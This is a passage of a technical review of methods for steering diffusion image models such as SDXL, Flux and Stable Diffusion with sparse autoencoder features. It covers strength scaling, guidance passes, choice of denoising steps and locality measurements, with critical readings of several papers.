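The two operations differ because feature directions overlap. The dictionary's 5,120 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 1,280 dimensions. For example, suppose $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the update is $4\mathbf{f}_1 + 5\mathbf{f}_2 = (7, 4)$. Modulating the first feature with $\beta = -1$ leaves $(3, 4)$, which is the second feature's full contribution. Directional ablation leaves $(0, 4)$, because it also removes the part of the second feature that points along $\mathbf{f}_1$. Modulation is the better test of a feature because it removes only what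 the SAE attributes to that feature, provided the attribution is right.

Overlap between feature directions is also a problem for amplification. With an activation of 4 and $\beta = 10$, the edit adds a vector of length 40. If another feature's direction has a dot product of 0.25 with the steered one, the edit also adds 10 along that direction, which is more than the steered feature's original activation. Some of the visible effect at high strengths may therefore come from neighbouring features. Adding a long vector can also disturb the image regardless of the vector's direction, which is why later comparisons with random directions are useful.

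### Why the original activations stay in place

It might seem more natural to run the activations through the SAE, change one coefficient in its code and decode the result. The trouble is that the SAE doesn't rebuild its input exactly. Write the update as $h = h' + e$, where $h'$ is the reconstruction and $e$ the remainder that the SAE missed. Changing the feature's coefficient by $\beta S$ and decoding gives

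$$h' + \beta S\,\mathbf{f} = h + \beta S\,\mathbf{f} - e$$

Steering this way also removes $e$, so the image changes even at $\beta = 0$, as it did when Surkov and colleagues replaced block updates with their reconstructions. A comparison with the original image would include this change in the feature's measured effect.

They therefore add the direction to the original update. Comparing two decoded images, one with the edit and one without, would also remove the unfair difference, but the baseline would no longer be the image the model normally makes.

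Xu and colleagues show how to edit the code without this cost. In their style experiment they decode only the difference between the edited code $z'$ and the original code $z$:

$$x' = x + W^{dec}(z' - z) = W^{dec}z' + b^{dec} + (x - \hat x)$$

The last term adds back the missing remainder. If only one coefficient changes, $W^{dec}(z' - z)$ is that change times the feature direction, so the procedure is the same as direct addition.

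*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) takes another route and blends an SAE-based reconstruction $\hat x$ into the activations:

$$\tilde x = x + \alpha(\hat x - x)$$

The default $\alpha$ is only 0.2 on FLUX.1 Dev, a diffusion transformer, to reduce garbling of the image, and 0.5 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. If $\hat x$ comes from an edited code, blending at 0.2 adds a fifth of the edit and a fifth of the reconstruction error. Direct addition avoids this trade-off because the experimenter can strengthen the edit without adding reconstruction error.

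The direction must, however, be in the same units as the activations, and many SAEs take normalized activations as input. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation as part of normalization, so it multiplies the direction's coordinates by those standard deviations before steering. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and another of 0.5. A direction that weights the two equally in the SAE's units weights the first a hundred times more in the model's units. Adding the unconverted direction would test a different vector from the one the SAE learned.

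### Making strengths comparable

A reader cannot tell whether a fixed strength such as $\alpha = 10$ is small or large without knowing how long the activation vectors are. The same is true of the absolute strength of 240 that Surkov and colleagues give for the brush edits in one figure.

Activation norms can vary widely between language models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average norms of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, and set maximum steering strengths of 1,000, 400 and 10 accordingly. An added vector with a norm of 10 is 29 percent of the average activation norm in the Llama model but 0.6 percent in the Qwen model. In diffusion models, the norms can also change from one denoising step to the next.

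Xu and colleagues tie the strength to the activations for this reason. Write $h_p(t)$ for the residual stream at position $p$ and denoising step $t$. After the edit it becomes

$$h^{\text{new}}_p(t) = h_p(t) + \rho\,R(t)\,M_p\,\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is the feature direction scaled to length one and $\rho$ is the relative strength. The reference scale is the root mean square of the activation norms,

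$$R(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\|h_p(t)\|^2}$$

taken over all positions in 200 unmodified generations, at the same block and the same step. They calibrate it separately for each generation setting. If $R(t)$ were 500 early on and 200 later, $\rho = 0.2$ would add vectors of length 100 and then 40. A constant length of 100 would have grown from a fifth of the typical activation to half of it.

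They try ten values of $\rho$ from 0.05 to 1.50. In a high-dimensional space, a feature direction is often roughly perpendicular to the rest of the activation. If so, at a position of typical norm, $\rho = 0.3$ turns the activation vector by about 17 degrees and lengthens it by 4 percent. At $\rho = 1.5$, the added vector is longer than the original, and adding it turns the activation by about 56 degrees and lengthens it by 80 percent. Strange images at this strength could simply result from activations that are far from anything the later layers normally receive.

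Since $R(t)$ is an average, the relative dose still varies between positions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports this problem with the Qwen model. The figure of 1,577 was an average over the positions of the prompt, while the positions of the model's answer averaged about 840. A strength of −1,000 should have lengthened the vectors by about 18 percent but lengthened them by 57 percent.

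An image grid with a few extreme positions would have the same problem. Suppose nine positions have a norm of 100 and one has a norm of 1,000. The root mean square is 330, so $\rho = 0.3$ adds a vector of length 99, about as long as the activation itself at nine of the ten positions. Checking the norms inside the mask would be sensible before relying on the root mean square.

Scaling makes the strengths comparable but doesn't determine which one to use. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, where the request was "red dress", raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the dress no closer to the request and nearly doubled the perceptual change in the rest of the image. Testing only 0.30 would have made the feature seem much less precise than it is, so testing several strengths is safer.

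### Adding to the update or to the stream

Surkov and colleagues add the direction to a block's update, while Xu and colleagues add it to the residual stream after the block. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) argues for editing the residual stream.

Their method suppresses unwanted concepts in Flux, mainly by steering the stream of text tokens that runs alongside the image tokens. They compute the steering vector without an SAE. They write pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", run each pair from the same seed and average the differences between the activations.

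Let $X^-$ be the stream entering a block for the prompt they start from and $R^-$ the block's update, with $X^+$ and $R^+$ for the prompt they want to imitate. If they measure the difference between the updates and add it to the update, the block's output becomes

$$X^- + R^- + (R^+ - R^-) = X^- + R^+$$

The desired output is $X^+ + R^+$, so an error of $X^+ - X^-$ remains. For example, suppose the stream is 10 and the update is 2 for the first prompt, and they are 13 and 6 for the second. The outputs are then 12 and 19. Adding the difference between the updates, 4, to the first output gives 16, while adding the difference between the outputs, 7, gives 19. The missing 3 is the difference between the streams, which comes from earlier blocks.

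The argument is correct, but it concerns how to obtain the vector. The block's output is its input plus its update, so adding a vector to the update gives the same result as adding it to the output. Surkov and colleagues would get identical images if they added the same vectors to the stream directly after the block.

The argument does apply to the choice of activations for training the SAE. A feature found in one block's update can account only for what that block writes. If an earlier block has already added "umbrella" to the stream, ablating the umbrella feature in a later block's update will leave that contribution in place. The picture may still contain an umbrella, but this would not show that the feature has no role. An SAE trained on the stream is better for removing the umbrella, while one trained on a block's update is better for studying what that block does.

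Konovalova and colleagues also compare their method with steering the output of the attention operation inside the block, which the block processes further before it reaches the stream. Both methods erased Snoopy from Flux Schnell about equally well. The CLIP similarity between the images and the Snoopy prompts fell from 28.0 to 18.6 with attention steering and to 18.7 with steering after the block. Attention steering changed images of other subjects more, as measured by FID, a distance between two sets of images. The FID was 74 for Pikachu and 56 for dogs with attention steering, against 40 and 37 with steering after the block.

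A test on nudity gave a similar result. Across 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 612 exposed body parts in the unmodified model's output. The stronger attention setting reduced this to 97, and steering after the block without a prompt-dependent gate reduced it to 85, with less damage to ordinary images. This is decent evidence that steering the post-block state works better than steering the attention output, at least for text tokens and averaged difference vectors. The comparison does not include the complete block update, which was the subject of their derivation.

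The full version of *SHIFT* varies the steering strength automatically. It multiplies a base strength by the similarity between the prompt and the concept, and by a factor that grows as a small classifier becomes more confident that the concept is present. This works well for a content filter because unrelated prompts stay nearly untouched. It would confound a test of a feature's causal role, since two prompts could respond differently only because they were steered at different strengths.

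The direction can also be added at several layers. On Flux, Surkov and colleagues add a feature from layer 18 to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, because this gave high-quality results. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so adding the feature at ten layers can produce up to ten times the stated strength. This method suits image editing, but it does not test what the feature does at layer 18 alone.

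### The two passes of classifier-free guidance

SDXL Turbo runs without guidance, so the experimenter only needs to add the feature direction in the single pass at each sampling step. SDXL uses guidance, which takes two passes per step, and the experimenter must decide what to do in each. That choice can change the size of a feature's effect several-fold.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, write the guided prediction as

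$$\tilde v = v_\varnothing + w(v_c - v_\varnothing) = w\,v_c + (1-w)\,v_\varnothing$$

with $v_c$ for the prompted prediction and $v_\varnothing$ for the unprompted one. This $w$ is one larger than the $w$ in Ho and Salimans's formula, so here $w = 1$ means no guidance. A change in the prompted pass reaches the result multiplied by $w$, and a change in the unprompted pass reaches it multiplied by $1 - w$, which is negative whenever guidance is on.

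Suppose that adding the feature changes the prediction of either pass by the same small amount $\delta$, and subtracting it changes the prediction by $-\delta$. The guided prediction then changes as follows.

Added to both passes:

$$w\delta + (1-w)\delta = \delta$$

Added to the prompted pass only:

$$w\delta$$

Added to the prompted pass and subtracted from the unprompted pass:

$$w\delta + (1-w)(-\delta) = (2w-1)\,\delta$$

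| Guidance weight $w$ | Both passes | Prompted pass only | Added and subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| 3 | $\delta$ | $3\delta$ | $5\delta$ |
| 5 | $\delta$ | $5\delta$ | $9\delta$ |
| 7 | $\delta$ | $7\delta$ | $13\delta$ |

Surkov and colleagues tried all three treatments in SDXL with a tiger-texture feature, number 4977 in the style block. Adding it to both passes produced no visible tiger texture, even at twice the strength used in the other two runs. The texture did appear when they added the feature to the prompted pass alone. Adding it to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted pass worked best, and this became their standard method for SDXL.

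The derivation predicts this order for any $w$ above 2. At $w = 5$, for example, the three runs would have had effects of $2\delta$, $5\delta$ and $9\delta$. The researchers don't state the guidance weight, so only the order can be checked, not the sizes. They explain the failure by saying that the effects in the two passes inhibit each other. Under the assumptions here, the cancellation is only partial. The unprompted pass cancels the extra amplification from guidance but leaves the plain effect of the feature, which may have been too small to see.

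By the same derivation, adding and subtracting has nearly twice the effect of adding in the prompted pass alone. Surkov and colleagues compared the two at the same strength, so adding and subtracting may "work best" only because it steers more strongly. A fair comparison would multiply the strength in the add-and-subtract run by $w/(2w-1)$, or about 0.56 at $w = 5$.

Real passes need not respond equally. If the changes are $\delta_c$ in the prompted pass and $\delta_\varnothing$ in the unprompted one, adding the feature to both gives

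$$w\,\delta_c + (1-w)\,\delta_\varnothing$$

With $w = 5$, a change of 1 in the prompted pass and 0.5 in the unprompted pass combine to 3. Changes of 1 and 1.5 combine to −1, so the guided prediction moves in the opposite direction from both passes. This could happen if the prompt already determines most of the image, so that the feature has less effect than it does without a prompt. If an experimenter adds a feature to both passes and sees the reverse of what the activation map suggested, they should check whether guidance caused the reversal before concluding anything about the feature.

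Modulation often avoids the problem because it adds the direction in proportion to the feature's activation. A tiger feature, for example, may be active when the prompt mentions a tiger and inactive in the unprompted pass. The edit then changes only the prompted pass, and the result is $w\delta$ even though the code applies the same rule to both passes. Features for things that appear with or without the prompt, such as general lighting, would behave more like a fixed addition.

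Meral and colleagues provide some independent support for the signs. They tested how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning they could reproduce by adding constant vectors to the activations of an otherwise unchanged model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they fitted separate vectors for the prompted and unprompted passes. Vectors for the prompted pass alone recovered more of the improvement than vectors for both. Adding only the unprompted-pass vectors from a full set lowered the scores for text rendering and human preference. They give the same explanation, that the vectors for the two passes point in similar directions and guidance subtracts one from the other. These are fitted vectors rather than SAE features, but the guidance formula treats any change in the predictions the same way.

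*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) always steers only the prompted pass. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies an SAE to Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It pushes the prompt's embeddings towards a feature and pushes the negative embeddings, which guidance steers away from, in the opposite direction.

Steering only the prompted pass is probably the simplest choice for measuring a feature's effect, because it leaves the unprompted prediction at the first step unchanged. It also suits SAEs trained only on activations from the prompted pass, such as those in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, because their directions may not describe the unprompted pass well. The choice doesn't arise in models that run a single pass per step, such as FLUX.1 Dev, which has guidance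 built in through distillation.

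## Choosing the denoising steps at which to intervene

In a 50-step generation, the experimenter can add the feature direction at every step, a few steps, or just one. Adding the same direction at the start can rearrange the whole picture, while adding it at the end can barely alter a texture.

### Why timing changes the effect

Part of the difference follows from the arithmetic of denoising. With $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ again for the proportions of image and noise, a change of $\delta$ in the predicted noise changes the estimate of the clean image by

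$$-\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\,\delta$$

Near the start, $\alpha_t$ might be 0.1 and $\sigma_t$ 0.995, which makes the factor about 10. Near the end, the two values are roughly swapped and the factor is about 0.1. The same change in the network's output therefore moves the estimate a hundred times further at the start. The finished image does not change a hundred times more, because the sampler goes only part of the way towards each estimate. But every later step also builds on the altered latent, and fewer steps remain after a late edit.

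The layout of the image also settles early. Tinaz and colleagues tested this by using only the SAE features to predict where objects would appear. At each grid position, they took the most active features, looked up the objects on those features' lists, and compared them with a noun from the prompt. Positions with a close match formed the predicted object mask. Over 5,000 prompts, features from the bottleneck block at the first step gave masks with an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished image. At that point, the model's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognizable. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the generation, although the features continued to get finer. For a picture of a church, the predicted mask at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features were the most active there.

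The early features are also less specific. The objects on a feature's list were less similar in meaning at the first step than at the last, and different features had more similar lists. An experimenter who steers at the first step may therefore not find a feature as specific as those available later.

### Placing objects and changing styles

Tinaz and colleagues then steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three windows. Time runs from $t = 1$, pure noise, to $t = 0$, the finished image. The early window covers $t$ from 1.0 to 0.6 (about 20 of the 50 steps), the middle window from 0.6 to 0.2 (about 20 steps) and the final window from 0.2 to 0 (about 10 steps). Each window has its own SAE, trained on activations from a single step, at $t = 1.0$ for the early window, 0.5 for the middle and 0 for the final. They made all the edits at the bottleneck block, which has an 8 by 8 grid of positions.

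The first task was to confine an object to one quadrant of the image. The researchers collected the set $C_o$ of all features whose lists contained the object's name. They wanted to set the coefficients of these features to $\beta$ inside the quadrant $S$ and to zero everywhere else. To avoid the SAE's reconstruction error, they edited the block update directly:

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \sum_{c \in C_o} \mathbf{f}_c$$

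where $m_{ij}$ is $\beta$ inside the quadrant and $-1$ outside it.

The two versions are not equivalent, although the paper describes them that way. Outside the quadrant, subtracting one unit of the direction sets a coefficient to zero only if it was 1. A coefficient of 4 would fall to 3, and a coefficient of 0 would fall to −1. Inside the quadrant, the edit adds $\beta$ to the existing coefficient instead of replacing it.

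The difference probably matters little to the result because the strengths were very large: 4,000 in the early window, 400 in the middle one and 1,000 in the final one. The researchers also multiply $\beta$ at each position by the length of the SAE's code there, since a single value did not suit all objects. Subtracting one unit is negligible by comparison, so the experiment mostly tests adding a group of features in one quadrant and provides little evidence about removing them elsewhere.

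For the second task, changing the style, they added a single feature at every position:

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \tilde\beta_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_c, \qquad \tilde\beta_{ij} = \frac{\|Z_{ij}\|}{\sum_{i,j}\|Z_{ij}\|}\,\beta$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the SAE's code at position $(i,j)$. This formula divides the strength among the positions. If all 64 codes had the same length, a strength of 10 would add only 0.16 of the direction at each one. The placement formula has no such division, so nobody should compare the two sets of strengths. The gap is so wide that anyone repeating the work should check the formulas against the released code.

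| Window | Placement strength | Placement success | Style strength | Style success | Gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,000 | 80% | 8 | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 400 | 35% | 10 | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 1,000 | 23% | 10 | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

A segmentation model found the object's centre of mass, and the edit succeeded if this point lay in the intended quadrant. The test used ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and all four quadrants. Chance is 25 percent, because an object that never moves is in the right quadrant for one target out of four. The final window's 23 percent is what one would expect if nothing moved. The middle window's 35 percent could easily be luck, because with one image for each of the 40 combinations of object and quadrant, it would mean 14 successes where chance gives 10. The early window's result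 is far outside the range that luck could easily explain.

The early edits were also ten times as strong as the middle ones, so timing was not the only difference. The pictures suggest that more strength would not have helped the middle edits, because even at 400 they distorted the image without moving the main objects. In one case, the researchers added the book features in the top-left quadrant. A tea cup there turned into a book, but the large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was. So in the middle window the features still changed content, but only locally.

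### Style edits and how to read their scores

The researchers chose three style features at $t = 0.5$ (cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings) and used them to steer generation on 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the words on the feature's list rose at all. LPIPS uses a vision network's activations to measure the perceptual distance between the edited image and the original, so a lower value means the two are more alike.

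The paper's text gives 78 percent for the early window and 69 percent for the final one, but its table has these reversed. The table is almost certainly right, because its values for individual features average 69 percent at the first step (77, 58 and 73) and 78 percent at the last (85, 73 and 76).

Any increase in CLIP similarity counts as a success, so an edit that changed the image at random might succeed about half the time. The early window's 69 percent is therefore weak. Its LPIPS of 0.653 indicates that these edits changed the image a great deal, and by eye they produced new compositions without the intended style. The final edits moved the image toward the intended style fairly reliably, but only slightly. Relative to how much they changed the image, they were about as effective as the middle edits. The gain in CLIP similarity divided by LPIPS is roughly 0.05 for both, against 0.01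 for the early window. The final window has half as many steps, so less total steering may explain some of its weakness, but probably not all of it, because stronger final edits still changed only minor textures.

Choosing the features at $t = 0.5$ could have favoured the middle window. For the other two windows, the researchers used the features whose object lists were closest in meaning, which may have been poor matches. The cartoon feature is somewhat reassuring, since its top images looked like cartoons in all three dictionaries. On its own it succeeded 77, 94 and 85 percent of the time, in the same order as the averages.

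### Why early edits needed so much strength

Tinaz and colleagues steer the U-Net's bottleneck, which the skip connections bypass. They suspect that these connections carry unedited information about the scene to the later layers, so the edit has to be strong enough to override it.

They name the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance as a second leak. This is harder to reconcile with the guidance formula, because if they steered only the prompted pass, as their choice of SAE suggests, guidance would multiply the resulting change in the prediction. They did not test the two leaks separately, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

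They expect diffusion transformers to avoid the problem because these models typically lack the U-Net's long skip connections. The absence of those connections would remove one path around the edited block, but a transformer's residual stream also carries earlier content past it.

### A different answer from switching the prompt

An experimenter can study timing without learned features by changing the prompt partway through generation. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) starts with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switches to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step and lets the generation finish. A vision-language model then checks whether the person looks old. Repeating this with many seeds and switching steps gives the probability that a concept introduced at each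 step appears in the image.

They tested switches for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour needed the earliest switches. Age and gender could be switched as late as about the middle of denoising, and accessories usually even later. In SDXL, a switch to add an accessory succeeded 70 percent of the time when 53 percent of the denoising remained, and 50 percent of the time when 41 percent remained.

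Style thus settles early in this study, whereas Tinaz and colleagues steered it best in the middle. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments treat the later steps differently. After a prompt switch, the new prompt guides every remaining step. The early feature edit stops at $t = 0.6$, and the original prompt, which does not mention a cartoon, guides the remaining 60 percent of the process. Those steps may restore the ordinary look. Sammani and colleagues also require the new style to be recognizable, while a small rise in CLIP similarity is enough to pass the test used by Tinaz and colleagues. Running the feature edit from the first step to the last, and then from progressively later starting points, would help settle the question.

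The right time to switch also depends on the model and the scene. SD 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use a training method called rectified flow, generally needed earlier switches than the other three models. Unusual combinations of subject and setting also generally needed earlier switches. A horse in a living room needed an earlier switch than a cat did, and a baby needed an earlier one at a bus stop than in a playground.

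### Sliding windows and SAEs from one-step models

Surkov and colleagues varied when they added single features during 25-step generation in SDXL. In one series, they started later each time but always continued to the last step (steps 0 to 25, 5 to 25, and so on up to 20 to 25). In another, they moved a five-step window from steps 0 to 5 up to steps 20 to 25. The sliding window is the better test of timing because it keeps the number of additions fixed, whereas in the first series a later start also means fewer additions.

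The experiments used features for tiger texture, giraffe pattern, fur, ears, beards, a cartoon look and an "evil" look on pictures of a pirate and a cat. Steering through all 25 steps changed the pictures most, and starting later preserved more of the original. When steering was limited to a sliding window of steps, features from up.0.1, the style block, started to work later than those from down.2.1, the composition block. This finding, based on a handful of pictures judged by eye, agrees with the result from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that layout comes before style.

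These features came from SAEs trained only on SDXL Turbo in its one-step mode, yet they also worked in SDXL. The researchers checked this transfer on 100 generated images. The SAEs' explained variance stayed high at every step of four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL, and their codes at neighbouring steps had very high cosine similarity after the first few steps. Features from one-step Flux Schnell likewise worked in example images from its four-step mode and from 25-step FLUX.1 Dev.

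Neither check proves that a feature keeps its meaning. Features can explain much of the variance and still be unusable, and codes at neighbouring steps can be similar even if the code drifts slowly over many steps. For example, if the code turned by 10 degrees in the same direction at every step, neighbouring codes would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after nine steps the code would be perpendicular to the original.

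Steering results are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues took their dictionaries for SANA-Sprint, a one-step model, and reused them on SANA, its multi-step teacher, adding the chosen direction at every step. They also built a reference direction from the difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt describing the desired image. The table gives the results with contrastive retrieval, averaged over 15 dictionaries.

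| | One-step model | Multi-step model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in alignment with the query, as a share of the reference | 79% | 82% |
| LPIPS outside the target, SAE feature | 0.160 | 0.239 |
| LPIPS outside the target, reference direction | 0.147 | 0.219 |

Relative to the reference, the SAE features did as well in the new model as in their original one. They disturbed the rest of the image more than they had in the original model, but so did the reference, and the features' LPIPS was about 9 percent higher than the reference's in both models. The extra disturbance therefore seems to come from steering a multi-step process and not from reusing the dictionary. Because the edits covered all the steps, they don't show whether the features work equally well at each one.

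### Finding when a change enters

SAEs trained separately for each step have no features in common, while a shared dictionary gives each feature the same direction at every step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* shares features across steps but gives each feature a different direction at each step. The paper uses activations from the bottleneck block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of the 50 steps, about ten apart. Activations at neighbouring kept steps are so alike that a linear prediction from the previous one explains 67 percent of the variance. If an SAE were trained on all six activations joined together, most of its features would therefore describe content carried over from earlier steps.

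They therefore train the SAE on what the prediction misses. With $a_i$ for the normalized activation at kept step $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ for the fitted prediction, the residual is

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

and the SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals. Suppose something enters at the third kept step and then fades by a fifth each time, so that the activations are 0, 0, 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.56. With a predictor that multiplies by 0.8, the input becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0. A feature can now describe the event by the moment it happened. To recover a direction for every step, the researchers run the prediction forward:

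$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the feature's part in residual $i$. In the example this returns the fading series. For steering, they hold each direction constant until the next kept step.

A feature's temporal profile measures how much each transition between kept steps contributes. As intended, a single transition accounts for at least three fifths of the profile for 64 percent of the features, compared with 4 percent for an SAE trained on the raw series.

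The researchers then tested whether the features could be used to identify the step at which a known change was introduced. They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, such as a cat and a tiger, and switched from the first prompt to the second at step 9, 19, 29 or 39. They compared the SAE's codes for the switched and unswitched generations within the edited object, and used a linear classifier to identify the switch step from the comparison. Its accuracy was 45 percent with the residualized SAE and 31 percent with the SAE trained on the raw series, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

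Earlier switches change the image more, so the classifier could have relied partly on the size of the difference. After the researchers scaled all differences to the same length, accuracy rose to 54 percent for the residualized SAE and fell to 27 percent for the other SAE. The features that changed, and not just the amount of change, therefore carried information about timing. Separate SAEs trained on the residuals of each step reached a higher accuracy, 63 percent, on the unscaled differences. Each of their features belongs to only one step, so the list of changed features almost reveals when the switch occurred, but researchers cannot use these SAEs to follow a feature from one step to the next. The designs steered images about equally well.

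A second test used no classifier. The researchers added up the temporal profiles of the five features that changed most and estimated the time of the change as the point where the total first reached half its peak. The estimate was correct in 60 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the SAE trained on the raw series. The 60 percent figure deserves some caution because the researchers had not specified this analysis in advance. The analysis they had specified, which used the classifier's own five features, was correct in 36 percent of cases. As a control, they generated 290 images using the second prompt from the first step, and the method correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of them.

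The approach also worked on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from category labels. Five features identified which of three steps the label was switched at in 62 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for an SAE shared across steps. This advantage disappeared once information about the size of the change was removed. In both models, the test detects when a prompt or label change reaches the activations, but it does not show that any of the features caused the resulting change in the image.

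### Choosing a window

For an older Stable Diffusion model with 50 steps, the first 20 steps are a reasonable starting point for placing objects and steps 20 to 40 for changing the style. These ranges should be adjusted for other models, particularly rectified-flow models, in which concepts usually settle earlier.

Switching the prompt partway through denoising is a good pilot experiment. Before testing whether a feature can add spectacles, for example, the experimenter can switch to a prompt with spectacles at different steps and see when the switch stops working. In the prompt-switch test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 90% of the images had an LPIPS below 0.63 in the edited region after a switch at step 9, and below 0.04 after a switch at step 39. A null result at step 39 would be almost no evidence that a feature is ineffective, because even the prompt can change very little by then.

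The same pilot can guide image editing. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching to the new prompt at a point where the change succeeds 50 to 70 percent of the time. In SDXL, moving from the 50 percent point to the earlier 90 percent point raised CLIP similarity with the new prompt from 0.224 to 0.245 but lowered similarity with the original image from 0.889 to 0.768. Feature edits involve a similar trade-off, but the best point may differ.

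To compare windows fairly, the experimenter should give them the same number of steps and the same strength relative to the activations. A run that covers every step also helps, since a short early edit may fail only because later steps undo it. If each window has its own SAE, the experimenter should check the images that most strongly activate the matched features, because a poor match could look like an effect of timing.

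Late windows are safer for measuring where the image changes. An early edit can move the object on which the feature was active. The activation region from the original image then no longer covers that object, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison shows a large change both where the object was and where it went.

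## Measuring change inside and outside the activation region

With the original image and the steered one side by side, the experimenter can check whether the picture changed where the feature was active. For every pixel $p$, take a distance $d$ between the two images, then average it over the pixels of a region $A$ and over the pixels of an outside area $O$:

$$C_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} d(I_p, I'_p), \qquad C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p \in O} d(I_p, I'_p)$$

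If $C_{\text{in}}/C_{\text{out}}$ is well above 1, the change was concentrated in the region. The ratio depends on how the experimenter draws the region and which distance measure they use.

### Three kinds of region

The SAE determines the activation region, the experimenter chooses the intervention mask, and a segmentation model produces the object mask by outlining objects in the finished image. Under proportional modulation, the intervention mask is every position where the feature is active. With a fixed addition, the intervention mask and the activation region might not overlap at all. If the feature is inactive in the original image, there is no activation region, so the average change inside it is undefined.

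In the overlap example, the dog covers 40 of the 256 patches, and the feature is active at 30 patches, 25 of which lie on the dog. Suppose the experimenter adds the direction in a box of 64 patches that contains the dog and all the active patches. In this example, we use invented amounts of change: 100 per pixel where the feature was active, 40 on the rest of the dog and 10 everywhere else in the image.

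| Region | Patches inside | Inside change | Outside change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | 30 | 100.0 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Object mask | 40 | 77.5 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Intervention mask | 64 | 59.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

All three rows describe the same pair of images. The activation region tests whether the map predicts where the image changes. The intervention mask shows how far a change spreads beyond the edited positions, regardless of the map. The object mask suits image editing, where a user wants the dress to turn red and the wall behind it to stay the same.

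When the experimenter edits only the region later measured as "inside", a high inside-to-outside ratio is partly a result of where the edit was made. Almost any vector added there, even a random one, would probably change that part of the picture most, so the ratio is weak evidence about the feature unless it is compared with the ratio for random directions.

Change outside an object mask is also not always a fault. *SteerFlow* (2026), an image-editing method for rectified-flow models, starts from an object mask because edits often bleed into the background. But many edits need structural change beyond the object's outline, such as adding a hat where there used to be sky. The method therefore enlarges the mask during generation, using the difference between the model's predictions for the original and edited images. Measuring against the original outline would count the hat as damage to the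 background.

### The locality test in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) judged from individual pictures that features of up.0.1, the style block, act very locally. They reported this in *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, the first version of the paper now called *One-Step is Enough*.

Their locality test checks this with numbers. For each feature, the researchers took images from the top 5 percent of those in which it is active, ranked by average activation. They regenerated these images with modulation at $\beta$ = −10, −5, 5 and 10, and compared each result with the original by Manhattan distance. This is the sum of the absolute differences in red, green and blue:

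$$d(I_p, I'_p) = |\Delta R| + |\Delta G| + |\Delta B|$$

Each channel runs from 0 to 255, so the maximum distance is 765. A pixel counts as inside if its patch has a higher activation than 50 percent of the image's patches, and as outside if its patch has zero activation. The comparison excludes pixels that meet neither condition. The average distances were as follows.

| β | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
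|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 148.2 / 116.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 | 105.3 / 38.4 | 125.0 / 26.8 |
| −5 | 124.2 / 94.4 | 39.4 / 18.5 | 77.7 / 23.7 | 73.1 / 16.4 |
| 5 | 101.4 / 78.7 | 33.2 / 15.2 | 63.6 / 23.3 | 68.6 / 21.9 |
| 10 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 98.9 / 34.7 |

The first number in each pair appears to be the change inside the active area, although the paper's caption gives the order as "outside/inside". In the text beside the table, the researchers report that features of the two up blocks change the active area more than the inactive one, and that the gap is smaller for down.2.1. The table fits this description only if the inside number comes first. In the caption's order, every block at every strength would have changed the image more where the feature was inactive.

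The caption is almost certainly wrong. The edit adds nothing at positions with zero activation, so it would be odd if the picture changed nearly five times as much there. The pictures in both versions of the paper also support the text. The version that Surkov and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 moves the case study to an appendix but still describes the effect of up.0.1 features as highly localized. On this reading, the ratios of inside to outside change are:

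| β | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
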